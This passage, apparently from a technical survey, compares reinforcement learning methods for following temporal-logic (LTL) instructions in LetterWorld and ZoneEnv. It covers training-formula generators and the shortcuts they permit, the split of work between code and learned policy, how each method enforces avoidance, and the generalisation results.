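The argument holds for any depth and any number of conjuncts, because no letter repeats and LetterWorld's layouts always leave a path around the obstacles.

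Success is guaranteed only if the agent has enough time. A route through the 25 blank squares to the next letter takes at most 26 moves, so six such routes could take 156 moves, but the limit is 75. An ordinary layout should need far fewer moves.

When given ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), the agent in effect carries out the stricter task of satisfying F (b ∧ F d) while avoiding a and c throughout. Any behaviour that satisfies the stricter task also satisfies the original, and the stricter task is always feasible. Given enough time, we therefore cannot tell from success on this generator's formulas whether an agent understands "avoid until" or only "avoid always".

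An agent can take longer than necessary if its rule is to avoid every negated letter and finish the first sequence before starting the second. With two sequences of three steps, the formula negates six letters, which occupy twelve squares. Only two of those letters are forbidden at the start, so the agent walks around eight squares that it could safely cross. The six goals can also be interleaved in 20 ways, some of them perhaps much shorter. With a discount of 0.94 per step, a detour of four steps reduces the agent's reward by 22 per cent.

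Training therefore does give the agent a reason to learn when bans end, which is the best reply to the worry about shortcuts. However, the incentive is fairly weak. It is absent from the 132 shortest formulas, where the episode ends with the ban, and elsewhere it matters only when an unnecessary obstacle lies on a good route. Dropping a ban too early is a much worse mistake than keeping it too long, since the agent can fail outright and get −1. Experiments with altered wordings are needed to test whether trained agents behave as the rule describes.

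### Letters that change roles

The rule fails when a letter must be both avoided and visited, as in ¬a U (b ∧ F a), where the agent runs out of time without breaking a ban.

The harmless formula ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U a)) defeats the permanent-obstacle rule in the same way, even though it has exactly the shape of a training formula of depth 2. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 formulas of this kind. If the generator had produced them alongside the 11,880 it does produce at depth 2, the rule would not have worked in training.

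Progression, however, rewrites ¬a U (b ∧ F a) to F a once the agent reaches b, which removes the negation. LTL2Action's agent could therefore pass this test by following a slightly different rule, "avoid whatever is currently negated". It would not need to know that bans end, because progression would have removed the ban.

A better test has a letter that is a goal first and forbidden later:

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬b U e)))).

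The agent has to reach b, then d, and then e without going back to b. The formula contains ¬b from the start, so an agent that avoids every negated letter won't step on b, whether it rereads the formula or not. To succeed, it has to recognise that the ban on b has not begun yet. The template is again one of the nine, and only the repeated letter is new.

Some hand-written test formulas contain the easier of these two patterns. In Jackermeier and colleagues' set for the robot arm, (¬pink U cyan) ∧ F (pink ∧ F red) forbids pink until the gripper has been to cyan and then requires pink. Another formula in the set, which starts ¬green U (red ∧ (¬purple U (green ∧ ..., makes each forbidden colour the next goal. An agent that treated bans as permanent would fail both formulas.

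### What later methods train on

Later methods changed the training tasks, partly for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Jackermeier and Abate wanted an agent that could handle arbitrary formulas, so they assumed no distribution over formulas. Their method, DeepLTL, trains on random reach-avoid sequences. Formulas appear only at test time, when a program converts them into sequences of the same type.

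This removes the limit set by the nine templates. Two formulas that look different can lead to the same sequence, and what counts as familiar now depends on the sequence's length and the number of propositions in each step. Jackermeier and colleagues say the sampler in their version excludes infeasible tasks, for instance by never asking for something the agent achieved in the preceding step, but they mention no general ban on repetition. Their description therefore allows the sequence "reach b, avoid a; then reach a, avoid c", which would be unsolvable if there were a permanent obstacle at a.

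If each step had one letter to reach and one to avoid, drawn uniformly, the forbidden letter of the first step would be the goal of the second in one of every eleven LetterWorld sequences, and in one of every three with ZoneEnv's four colours. That is often enough that an agent would lose a noticeable amount of reward by treating forbidden propositions as permanent obstacles. The sequences still have a maximum length and a maximum number of forbidden propositions per step, so a formula that bans many letters at once can fall outside the agent's training experience even when its grammar is simple.

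StructLTL also trains on sequences, but its steps contain Boolean conditions such as "carrying a vase and in region A". Its formula generator draws these conditions from a pool that the researchers define for each environment. The conditions include combinations of propositions that letters and colours cannot express, so whether a test formula is new also depends on what is in the pool.

*One Subgoal at a Time* trains GenZ-LTL on single subgoals instead of sequences. Each subgoal has one thing to reach and a possibly empty set of things to avoid, which never includes the thing to reach. The program draws subgoals uniformly. ZoneEnv has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible subgoals if the set to avoid can be any selection of the three other colours and open floor is never something to reach or avoid. The agent can practise all of them, as it could practise the 36 original formulas.

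An agent trained on single subgoals cannot confuse "until" with "always", because the task ends when it reaches the goal and the next subgoal comes with its own list of bans. It also cannot learn about order, so a program has to supply the order at test time, and the agent gets no practice in preparing for a later goal. GCRL-LTL's training tasks are simpler still, with one proposition to reach and no bans. At test time, GCRL-LTL handles avoidance by blocking actions that appear to lead to a forbidden proposition.

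*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* describes how SemLTL returned to training on formulas, in stages that generally begin with formulas like F a and become harder as the agent improves. In Jackermeier and colleagues' version, the templates cover sequences of goals, sequences that also include things to avoid, and tasks like "reach a and stay there". This range is wider than the avoidance grammar's and includes infinite-horizon tasks, but the agent can still meet only tasks that fit the templates.

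The SemLTL paper also introduces families of test formulas of adjustable size. The "local safety" family offers several alternatives, each a chain like those in the avoidance grammar, and the agent has to complete only one. The "global safety" family has a single proposition to avoid throughout. An agent that treats all bans as permanent can do well on both families, even though their names suggest a direct comparison between temporary and permanent bans. It only needs to pick an alternative in which no forbidden letter is also a goal. The global family would detect the reverse error, in which an agent forgets a ban after completing the first step.

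| Method | One training task | Can something forbidden become a later goal in the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action (original avoidance tasks) | A formula from one of nine templates | No, because letters never repeat |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of things to reach and avoid | Apparently yes |
| StructLTL | A sequence of Boolean conditions to reach and avoid | Apparently yes, depending on the pool |
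| SemLTL | A formula from several families of templates | Depends on the templates |
| GenZ-LTL | One subgoal with its bans | No, because there is no later goal |
| GCRL-LTL | One proposition to reach | No, because there are no bans |

Training in stages makes it harder to know which formulas an agent has trained on. The original LTL2Action mixed short and long formulas from the first episode, and the short ones served as an implicit curriculum. In Jaxolotl, four of the six methods, including LTL2Action, can use explicit stages. The program opens the next stage once the recent success rate at the hardest stage reached so far passes a threshold, and the parallel copies of the environment then move up gradually. An agent that learns slowly may therefore spend most of its training on short tasks, so two runs of the same method can train on different mixes of tasks.

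It is easier to check whether a test formula is new in Jaxolotl, because Jackermeier and colleagues draw all training tasks in advance. For methods that train on formulas, a researcher can check the list of training tasks to see whether the agent could have seen the test formula in training, and whether any training formula had the same template or gave a letter two roles.

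## How much of the composing is left to the learned policy

A formula can be new to an agent even when every input to its network is familiar. Every method in this field combines a learned policy with hand-written code that does part of the work of turning a formula into behaviour. In some designs, the code only updates the formula as the agent acts. In others, it finds the possible ways to complete the task and gives the policy one step at a time.

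The formula F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d requires the agent to reach a and then c, without touching b in between, and to visit d at some point. It is short enough to follow through each design. Jackermeier and Abate used it as a test in LetterWorld, and *One Subgoal at a Time* used it again.

### The example as an automaton

Because only one letter can be true at a time in LetterWorld, an automaton for this formula needs six states, including "done". Blank squares and other letters leave the state unchanged.

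| State | What remains | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d | Has a | Start | Start | Has d |
| Has a | ((¬b U c) ∨ F (a ∧ (¬b U c))) ∧ F d | Has a | Start | Needs d | Has a and d |
| Needs d | F d | Needs d | Needs d | Needs d | done |
| Has d | F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) | Has a and d | Has d | Has d | Has d |
| Has a and d | (¬b U c) ∨ F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) | Has a and d | Has d | done | Has a and d |

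If the agent touches b on the way from a to c, it only has to visit a again. No finite behaviour can violate this formula, since the agent could always still visit a, c and d.

Three routes lead from Start to "done" without repeating a state: a, c, d; a, d, c; and d, a, c. Completing the task efficiently involves finding these routes, picking the quickest one on the current grid, recording how far the agent has got, and choosing each move. In all seven designs below, code records the agent's progress, either by progression or by tracking the state of an automaton. (Kuo and colleagues' networks had to store this information themselves.) The designs differ mainly in how they find the routes and pick one.

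### Policies that read the whole task

LTL2Action leaves both of these to the network. Code progresses the formula after every move, and a graph neural network processes its syntax tree, which has a node for each operator and each letter. The network gives every node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using its neighbours' lists. The policy receives the resulting summary of the formula along with the grid. The graph network and the policy are trained together, from reward alone.

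The tree for the example starts with ten nodes. When the agent reaches a, progression produces the formula in the second row of the table, whose tree has fifteen nodes even though less of the task remains. The network must have learnt to infer from this tree that the agent should now look for c, that b would undo its progress, and that it can reach d later, because no code provides this information. Once the agent reaches c, only F d is left, and the tree has two nodes.

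RAD-embeddings, a method by Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2024), gives the network an automaton instead of a formula. A translator has already computed the effect of each event, so an arrow from "Has a" to Start shows what b does, but the network still has to find a path through the graph. Yalcinkaya and colleagues pretrain the encoder on "reach-avoid derived" (RAD) automata, and the policy then learns to use the encoder's output. In Jackermeier and Abate's comparison, the method matched DeepLTL's success rate on automata with up to eight states. Its success rate was much lower than DeepLTL's on two automata with 15 and 19 states, though its results on those two varied widely between training runs. RAD-embeddings uses deterministic finite automata, which cannot represent infinite-horizon tasks.

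In SemLTL, the policy also receives an encoding of the current automaton state's labels. The translator in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* labels each state with two formulas, whereas ordinary translators only number the states. The main formula is the part of the instruction that remains to be satisfied, and it changes by progression. The breakpoint formula tracks goals that must recur forever. For G F a it is F a, and each time the agent visits a, the automaton signals acceptance and the breakpoint formula resets.

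Nothing recurs in the example, so the information is in the main formula. Apart from any changes the translator makes to put it into a standard form, this formula should match the "What remains" column, which LTL2Action's network also takes as input. SemLTL's translator builds a state only when the agent reaches it, so a run that visits a, c and d needs four of the six states. This saving matters little here, but automata for large formulas can be too big to build in full.

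### Policies that follow a plan

In GCRL-LTL, by Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), a weighted graph search over the automaton selects a sequence of propositions, and the single-proposition policy carries them out in order. If the search selects a, c, d, the policy receives "a" until the agent gets there, then "c", then "d". Its input doesn't include d while the agent is pursuing c, so the policy is myopic, meaning that it acts on the current subgoal without regard to later ones.

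DeepLTL instead uses code to list the routes and a learned value function to pick one. Let δ(q, e) be the automaton state that follows q when event e happens, and let s be the current state of the world.

1. A depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before trying another, collects every path from the current automaton state to a cycle containing an accepting state.
2. Each path becomes a reach-avoid sequence σ = ((A⁺₁, A⁻₁), (A⁺₂, A⁻₂), …). In symbols, the step from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁ has A⁺ᵢ = {e : δ(qᵢ, e) = qᵢ₊₁} to reach and A⁻ᵢ = {e : δ(qᵢ, e) is neither qᵢ nor qᵢ₊₁} to avoid.
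3. The value function V(s, σ) estimates how much discounted reward the policy would earn by following σ from s. The program picks the sequence with the highest estimate, σ* = argmax V(s, σ).
4. The policy acts on σ* until the automaton changes state. The program then chooses again from the new state.

From Start, the three candidates are:

- reach a, avoid d; reach c, avoid b and d; reach d
- reach a, avoid d; reach d, avoid b and c; reach c, avoid b
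- reach d, avoid a; reach a; reach c, avoid b

Suppose the nearest d is three moves from the agent and the nearest a is four moves away in the opposite direction. From a, it is two moves to c and two more to the other d. From the first d, it is six moves back to a. The routes take 8, 10 and 11 moves. If the value function were perfectly accurate and each move multiplied the final reward by 0.94, the scores would be 0.61, 0.54 and 0.51. DeepLTL would choose the route a, c, d and skip the nearer d.

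Code can find the three sequences but cannot compute these scores, because the translator has no information about the grid. The value function also helps discard needlessly long plans. Once the agent has reached a, the search returns "c, then d" and "d, then c", but also "b, then d, then a, then c". This last plan is a valid path through the table, but it should score lower because it is longer.

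The policy receives the entire chosen sequence. A network first turns each set of events into a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the order of the events in the set. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then combines these lists from the last step to the first, so that it processes the most urgent step last. For infinite-horizon tasks, the program repeats the cycle a fixed number of times and then ends the sequence.

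The Boolean conditions in StructLTL's sequences can be more compact than DeepLTL's representation. In Warehouse, "carrying a vase" is true in 8 of the 16 combinations of propositions that can occur. DeepLTL would list all eight, while a Boolean formula needs only the one proposition.

### One subgoal and a simplified view

GenZ-LTL performs the same kind of search but splits the paths into single subgoals, written σ = (α⁺, A⁻) for the event to reach and those to avoid. The program picks

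σ* = argmax [V_r(s^σ) − λ(s^σ) V_h(s^σ)],

where s^σ is the state as the policy sees it for that subgoal. V_r estimates the reward for reaching the target, V_h estimates the worst breach of a ban on the way, and λ is a learned weight.

From Start, the candidates are "reach a" and "reach d", with nothing to avoid. On the grid described above, a is four moves away and d is three, so their scores are about 0.78 and 0.83. GenZ-LTL would therefore go to d first and take 11 moves instead of 8. This layout was deliberately chosen to be unfavourable, but over random layouts, *One Subgoal at a Time* found that successful GenZ-LTL runs on this formula took 7.4 moves on average, against 8.1 for DeepLTL.

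After the agent reaches a, the subgoals depend on how the translator builds the automaton. Under the paper's definition, an event is on the avoid list if it triggers a transition that no accepting run uses. In the table above, b leads from "Has a" back to Start, from which the agent can still finish, so b would not be on the list. But the definition also covers nondeterministic automata, in which a run can commit to one particular visit to a. After that, b is a dead end and goes on the list, so the subgoal is "reach c, avoid b", as a human reader would expect.

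The next step, observation reduction, uses a hand-written function to remove everything irrelevant to the subgoal from the policy's input. In LetterWorld, the function marks every c as "reach", every b as "avoid" and every other square as "neutral". The policy would therefore receive the same input if the subgoal were "reach f, avoid e" and the grid had f in place of c and e in place of b. In ZoneEnv, the function passes on the lidar readings for the target colour and merges those for the forbidden colours, keeping the closest forbidden zone in each direction. With four colours and 16 directions, this reduces 64 readings to 32.

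The paper's straightforward alternative describes the subgoal to the policy with one bit for each proposition and one for each possible combination of propositions, which in LetterWorld would take 12 + 4,096 = 4,108 bits. Reduction eliminates this description, but it works only if the agent senses the different propositions in the same way, and someone has to write the reduction function for each environment.

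GenZ-LTL also has a rule for subgoals that turn out to be impossible. For ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), the search produces the subgoal "blue and green at once" even when no zones overlap. If the agent hasn't reached a subgoal within a time limit based on how long subgoals took in training, the program, not the learned policy, rules it out and tries another.

### How each design enforces avoidance

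LTL2Action and DeepLTL learn avoidance from a penalty of −1 for a breach, which the policy can trade against speed. In ZoneEnv, Jackermeier and Abate discount rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step. Suppose a robot there can reach blue in 100 steps, with a one-in-ten chance of sliding into a forbidden zone. Even if the penalty is not discounted, this route is worth about 0.9 × 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.64. A safe detour of 230 steps is worth 0.63, so the policy that maximises reward takes the riskier route.

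DeepLTL's code also decides which bans to pass to the policy. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every event that leaves the chosen path was too restrictive, so their program keeps an event on the avoid list only if it would lower the best available value by at least 0.4. In the example, an agent that has just reached a and is four moves from finishing has a value of about 0.78. The ban on b would stay only if touching b left at least 16 moves to go. The agent is standing on an a, so returning to one after touching b would rarely take that long, and the program would probably tell the policy to reach c and avoid nothing. This is reasonable, because touching b only delays the agent. But the operator U, which looks like the hard part of the formula, might then have no effect on the policy's input. If breaking a ban makes the task impossible, there is no sequence left to follow, so that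 ban presumably stays on the list.

In GCRL-LTL, a value function estimates how easily the agent can reach a forbidden letter or zone. This also indicates how close the agent is to it, so code blocks moves when the value exceeds a threshold. Jackermeier and Abate set the threshold at 0.92 in LetterWorld and 0.9 in ZoneEnv. With accurate values and the usual discounts, these thresholds correspond to about one move from a forbidden letter and about 50 steps from a forbidden zone.

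The graph search in GCRL-LTL ignores bans, so it can choose a target that the agent cannot reach safely. Jackermeier and Abate built a ZoneEnv layout to expose this problem. The robot could go to green or yellow but had to avoid blue on the way. GCRL-LTL headed for green and succeeded in 9.2 per cent of episodes. DeepLTL, which accounts for bans when scoring routes, succeeded in 79.6 per cent.

GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a constraint. A safety signal h is 1 in a forbidden state and −1 elsewhere, and V_h estimates the highest value of h that the agent will meet. Training maximises the reward for reaching the target, subject to V_h ≤ 0 wherever a safe route exists. Those states are not known in advance, so a second network learns a multiplier λ that sets the weight given to risk in each state. Training raises λ where the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it towards zero where the policy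 is well within it. A fixed penalty of −1 can leave the agent with an incentive to risk entering a forbidden state, which a high enough λ removes. The policy is still learned, so avoidance is not guaranteed. *One Subgoal at a Time* reports that GenZ-LTL's agents entered forbidden zones in about 1 per cent of ZoneEnv episodes.

### Composition by the system and by the network

Agents such as DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL can satisfy very complex formulas because a translator and a search compose the subgoals, while the policy handles only a short sequence or a single step. Jackermeier and Abate report that DeepLTL satisfied one LetterWorld formula in 98 per cent of episodes, although it nests several "untils" and conditionals, mentions 11 letters and produces an automaton with 656 states. On ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which needs only two subgoals, the rate was 82 per cent. This shorter formula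 bans five letters at once, whereas training had banned at most three per step. The size of the formula affected difficulty for the agent much less than the contents of each step did.

The division of labour makes sense as engineering. Exact algorithms already translate LTL into automata, and a network that learnt to do it from reward would be less reliable. Someone who wants a robot to obey an instruction has no reason to care which component interprets it. *One Subgoal at a Time* goes further and argues against giving the policy even a sequence of subgoals. If each subgoal in LetterWorld has one letter to reach and any selection of the other eleven to avoid, there are 24,576 subgoals and about 15 trillion sequences of three. A policy trained on short sequences may be given longer ones in use, and later subgoals may not yet be useful to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

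Splitting up the task can hide later steps that affect what the policy should do now. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* gives the example "approach shelf, then pick up hammer", where a robot that receives only the first half doesn't know which shelf to approach. Jackermeier and colleagues find the same trade-off across their benchmark. Methods that can plan ahead struggle as the number of propositions grows, while those that scale better are myopic and depend on observation reduction.

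Success on a new formula is weak evidence that the network composes when code has done the composing. GenZ-LTL's policy never receives an operator, a letter or a second subgoal. If a bug in the translator swapped the two sides of every "until", the policy would carry out the wrong tasks just as competently, and nothing in its input could reveal the mistake. The translator, not the policy, encodes what "until" means. The policy can reach one kind of place while avoiding another in layouts it has never seen, which is a useful skill but a different one from combining temporal operators.

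DeepLTL is an intermediate case. Its policy never sees U either, but it does receive later subgoals in order, and its value function has to evaluate whole sequences. It can therefore combine steps into an efficient route, but it cannot derive the steps from the operators. LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and SemLTL leave more to the network, so success on an unfamiliar formula or automaton is better evidence of what the network has learnt. For the same reason, a low score for one of them is not directly comparable with a high score for GenZ-LTL as a test of the network. GenZ-LTL outscored DeepLTL on hand-written formulas even though its policy has less composing to do, which suggests that those formulas could be satisfied without any composing in the network.

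### What composition in the network would look like

A network that composes should respond to later goals as well as the current one. Suppose a grid has one c near a d and another near an e. The agent should go to the c near d if its task is to reach c and then d, and to the other c if its task is to reach c and then e. GenZ-LTL's policy cannot do this because the grid and current subgoal are the same for both tasks, so it receives the same input.

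An agent could also have memorised what to do for each pair of letters. To rule this out, researchers could withhold from training every sequence in which d directly follows c, while keeping sequences that pair c and d with other letters. If the agent still picks the right c on the withheld sequences, it has combined two familiar goals in a way it never practised.

Environments can test whether a network that takes formulas as input has learnt the operators themselves. When b lies on the shortest path from a to c, an agent that has reached a should walk around b under F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) but straight through it under F (a ∧ F c). A network that makes this distinction in templates absent from training, without a search that lists what to avoid, has learnt something general about "until".

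Such tests need a control policy that receives one subgoal at a time from the same translator and search. If this policy does as well as the full method, the test did not require the network to compose anything.

| Method | Done by code | Given to the policy | Left to the networks | How it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Progresses the formula | Encoded syntax tree of what remains | Working out the subgoals, their order and the bans | Learned from a penalty of −1 |
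| RAD-embeddings | Builds the automaton and tracks its state | Encoded automaton | Finding a route through the automaton | Learned from reward |
| SemLTL | Builds labelled states as the agent reaches them | Encoded labels of the current state | Working out the subgoals, their order and the bans | Learned from reward |
| GCRL-LTL | Builds the automaton and searches it for a route | One proposition to reach | Reaching it | Threshold on how close a forbidden proposition seems |
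| DeepLTL | Builds the automaton, lists the routes and drops minor bans | A whole reach-avoid sequence | Scoring the routes and following the best one | Learned from a penalty of −1 |
| StructLTL | Turns the task into a sequence of conditions | A sequence of Boolean formulas | Reading the conditions and acting on them in order | Conditions to avoid at each step |
| GenZ-LTL | Builds the automaton, lists the subgoals, relabels the view and switches after a timeout | "Reach", "avoid" and "neutral" | Scoring the subgoals and reaching the best one | Explicit constraint with a learned multiplier |

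## Tests on fresh and larger formulas from the training generator

The simplest way to test an agent on unseen formulas is to draw new ones from the training generator. A harder test first raises the generator's size settings. Vaezipoor and colleagues ran both tests on LTL2Action and were the first to report this kind of evidence in full, although Kuo and colleagues had tested longer formulas a year earlier. Other methods have outscored LTL2Action in later comparisons, but the experiment is still worth describing in detail because it increased the depth of the formulas and the number of sequences separately, with very different results.

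### The baselines

LTL2Action's main agent reads the remaining formula with a graph network. Vaezipoor and colleagues also trained versions that kept progression but read the formula as a string of symbols, using a recurrent network such as a GRU (gated recurrent unit). Comparing the main agent with these versions shows how much the graph network contributes. Three other agents served as baselines.

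One agent has a memory but never receives the formula. Its results show whether a single routine would satisfy most formulas. In training, it did worse than every agent that used progression.

Another agent reads the original formula throughout the episode and has to remember what it has already done, which tests whether memory can replace progression. It is based on Kuo and colleagues' agent but doesn't assemble its network from reusable parts. It was also handicapped in training because corrections to its memory reached back only four steps, while a single trip between letters can take six. Vaezipoor and colleagues found no improvement when they extended that reach. Even so, the low scores are evidence only against this particular network, and an agent with a better memory might do better.

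The last baseline is myopic. For each letter, hand-written code tells the agent whether touching it now would progress the formula, have no effect or make the formula impossible to satisfy. The agent does not see what comes afterwards, so comparing against it shows how much reading the whole task helps.

### The scores

Each figure below is an average over 30 training runs with different random seeds and 100 test episodes per run. The larger avoidance formulas have either one sequence of six steps, when training used at most three steps, or three sequences of two steps, when training used at most two sequences. For Partially-Ordered Tasks, the version of the paper with these scores lists six or seven steps, or five or six sequences. Another version lists fifteen steps and twelve sequences. Each cell shows the total reward, followed by the discounted return in brackets.

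| Agent | Avoidance: fresh | Avoidance: deeper | Avoidance: more sequences | Partially-Ordered: fresh | Partially-Ordered: deeper | Partially-Ordered: more sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, progression | 0.98 (0.66) | 0.98 (0.33) | 0.57 (0.14) | 1.00 (0.47) | 0.99 (0.19) | 0.99 (0.22) |
| Same, pretrained in LTLBootcamp | 0.97 (0.65) | 0.99 (0.35) | 0.64 (0.18) | 1.00 (0.48) | 0.99 (0.20) | 1.00 (0.23) |
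| GRU, progression | 0.97 (0.65) | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.67 (0.22) | 1.00 (0.46) | 0.90 (0.16) | 0.99 (0.21) |
| GRU, no progression | 0.32 (0.22) | −0.03 (−0.01) | −0.35 (−0.16) | 0.87 (0.24) | 0.24 (0.02) | 0.66 (0.07) |
| Myopic | 0.82 (0.42) | 0.41 (0.01) | 0.32 (−0.05) | 1.00 (0.40) | 0.98 (0.14) | 0.99 (0.16) |

Since a success earns +1 and a violation −1, the average total reward is the success rate minus the violation rate. A score of 0.98 means that the agent satisfied between 98 and 99 per cent of the formulas. A lower score is less informative, because 0.57 could mean 57 per cent successes and no violations, or about 78 per cent successes and 21 per cent violations. The agent without progression scored −0.35, so it must have violated at least 35 per cent of its formulas. An agent cannot violate a Partially-Ordered Task, so the average total reward on those tasks is the success rate.

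The discounted return also depends on speed, because rewards are multiplied by 0.94 for each step. For the graph network, it falls from 0.66 on fresh formulas to 0.33 on deeper avoidance formulas. If all successes within each set took equally long, these returns would correspond to about 6 moves for the fresh formulas and 18 for the deeper ones. Most of the fall comes from longer tasks, since the deeper formulas have six letters to visit and the fresh ones about three on average. Total reward and discounted return can even differ in sign. With three sequences, the myopic agent has a total reward of 0.32 and a discounted return of −0.05, because its violations come early and its successes late.

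On fresh Partially-Ordered Tasks, the myopic agent and the graph network both satisfy practically every formula and differ only in speed. The myopic agent's return is 0.40 and the graph network's is 0.47, which means the myopic agent takes between two and three more moves.

The myopic agent's much poorer results on avoidance may be due less to myopia than to the labels it receives. Once the agent has reached b in ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), touching a, c or d changes the remaining formula. If the code counts any change as progress, it gives all three letters the same label, although c sends the agent back to the start and only d completes the task. Partially-Ordered Tasks have no such setbacks, and the myopic agent scores at least 0.98 on all of them. GenZ-LTL is also myopic but receives the target and the letters to avoid separately, and it does far better on avoidance.

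Vaezipoor and colleagues claim on their conference poster that the approach "robustly generalizes to instructions up to 3× larger than those in training". The factor of three matches the Partially-Ordered tests with fifteen steps or twelve sequences. However, the chart beside the claim shows the avoidance scores from the depth test, where formulas were only twice as deep as in training, and omits the weaker result for three sequences. It also gives the myopic agent 0.88 on training tasks and 0.71 on larger ones, instead of 0.82 and 0.41, so that baseline's scores are less certain than the others.

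### Why depth is the easier test

The graph network scored 0.98 on one kind of larger formula and 0.57 on the other. Size alone can't explain the difference, because both kinds have as many letters as the largest training formula and, like it, have syntax trees with 29 nodes.

A chain is easier because the agent can act on its outermost part alone. In ¬a U (b ∧ …), it should go to b and avoid a whatever the dots stand for, so it could ignore them and still make the right next move, or at least a safe one. After it completes three of the six steps, the rest of the task is a three-step chain like those it practised in training.

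The agent can satisfy a long chain without information about every step at the start. The encoder's graph network passes messages between neighbouring nodes eight times, so only nodes within eight edges of the root of the tree can influence the summary that the policy receives. In a chain, the letters of the first step are two edges from the root, those of the second step are four, and so on. The fifth and sixth steps of a six-step formula are therefore out of range at the start, yet the agent satisfied 98 per cent of these formulas.

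Vaezipoor and colleagues give two reasons why the limit did no harm: the most immediately relevant information tends to be near the root, and progression generally makes the formula smaller. The second reason suits Partially-Ordered Tasks better than avoidance. Take the three-step chain ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))). After b and then d, progression leaves

(¬e U f) ∨ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f))) ∨ (the original formula).

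The agent needs only the first alternative, and the other two give it another chance to satisfy the formula. In a six-step chain these unneeded alternatives accumulate, and without further simplification the tree grows from 29 nodes at the start to 104 just before the last letter. The current step's letters are still at most seven edges from the root, so the graph network can find them. The GRU reads the formula as one long string, and the unneeded alternatives may be why its score falls to 0.40.

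Because of the second chances, an agent that has reached b fails the chain outright only if it makes at least two mistakes.

Three sequences side by side are much less forgiving:

(¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d))) ∧ (¬e U (f ∧ (¬g U h))) ∧ (¬i U (j ∧ (¬k U l))).

At the start, reaching a, e or i ends the episode with −1. Reaching b removes the immediate danger from a, but e and i still end the episode. In training, the agent never had more than two such letters to avoid at the start. It also can't follow only one part of the formula, as it can with a chain, because a route to b that is safe for the first sequence may cross an e or an i. Until the agent finishes one of the three sequences, the remaining formula combines more parts than any in training. Every letter is within six edges of the root, so distance from the root isn't the difficulty.

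The Partially-Ordered results support this explanation. Those formulas also had more sequences than the ones in training, but no bans, and the agent still satisfied 99 per cent of them. The comparison is imperfect, because a confused agent can complete a Partially-Ordered Task by chance as it wanders.

With three avoidance sequences, the GRU with progression scored 0.67, above both graph networks, so the graph network's advantage appears only on deeper formulas. The table has no confidence intervals, so the order of 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67 may be partly due to chance, but all three are far below 0.97.

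### Kuo and colleagues' longer formulas

Kuo and colleagues measured a formula's size by counting its operators and symbols, and they trained on formulas of up to 10 elements. Their Symbol domain has no map. The agent has five symbols and must produce a 15-step sequence that satisfies the formula, and any error counts as failure. Craft is a seven-by-seven grid where the agent collects and carries resources. The table gives success rates in per cent.

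| Domain and agent | Training formulas | New, up to 10 | New, 10–15 | New, 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol: full network | 97 | 90 | 60 | 39 |
| Symbol: formula as a single vector | 65 | 74 | 39 | 23 |
| Symbol: no formula | 12 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Craft: full network | 73 | 67 | 52 | 57 |
| Craft: formula as a single vector | 54 | 59 | 36 | 31 |
| Craft: no formula | 43 | 48 | 38 | 31 |

In the Symbol domain, building the network from one part per operator or symbol clearly helped, including on longer formulas. Unfamiliar formulas probably hurt performance more than the fall from 97 to 90 per cent suggests, because the new sets seem to have been a little easier. In both domains, the agent that never saw a formula did slightly better on the new formulas than on the training ones.

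Formula length was a poor measure of difficulty in Craft, where the full network did better on the longest formulas than on those of medium length. The longest formulas averaged 18 elements and the short ones 8, but their automata differed less, averaging 4.4 and 3.4 states. In the Symbol domain, the average number of states rose from 4.2 for the short formulas to 6.7 for the longest, and success fell much further than in Craft.

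These results can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of added conjuncts, because a longer random formula may have more of both. They also can't separate reading the formula from remembering progress, since the network had to do both.

Kuo and colleagues also varied the number of training formulas. In the Symbol domain, success on new formulas of up to 10 elements rose from 65 per cent after training on 1,000 formulas to 90 per cent after 10,000. They fitted a logarithmic curve to their results and predicted nearly perfect scores with about 24,000 training formulas. But a logarithmic curve keeps rising past 100 per cent, so it can't be right near that limit. The prediction also doesn't cover longer formulas.

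### Later versions of the size test

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) repeated the depth test on a larger scale in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, which introduced StructLTL. They trained on sequences of at most two steps and tested on randomly sampled chains of up to twelve, built from nested "eventually" operators. StructLTL kept a high success rate and did better than the baselines. Its architecture uses the same property of chains that helped LTL2Action. When the network combines the current step with later ones, it penalizes later steps more the further away they are, so distant steps tend to have little influence on the next move.

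Their other test concerned conditions that must hold at the same moment. In Warehouse, training joined at most two conditions with ∧, and the test tasks joined three. Like LTL2Action's test with extra conjuncts, this combines familiar parts in a new way, but LTL2Action's conjuncts are whole sequences. StructLTL completed the six tasks in 77 to 97 per cent of episodes. DeepLTL's success rate was 70 to 78 per cent on three tasks and 4 to 12 per cent on the other three. Jackermeier and colleagues attribute StructLTL's advantage to its Boolean formulas, which let the policy reuse what it has learned about each condition. A version of GenZ-LTL without observation reduction was in between, at 45 to 77 per cent, with wide confidence intervals.

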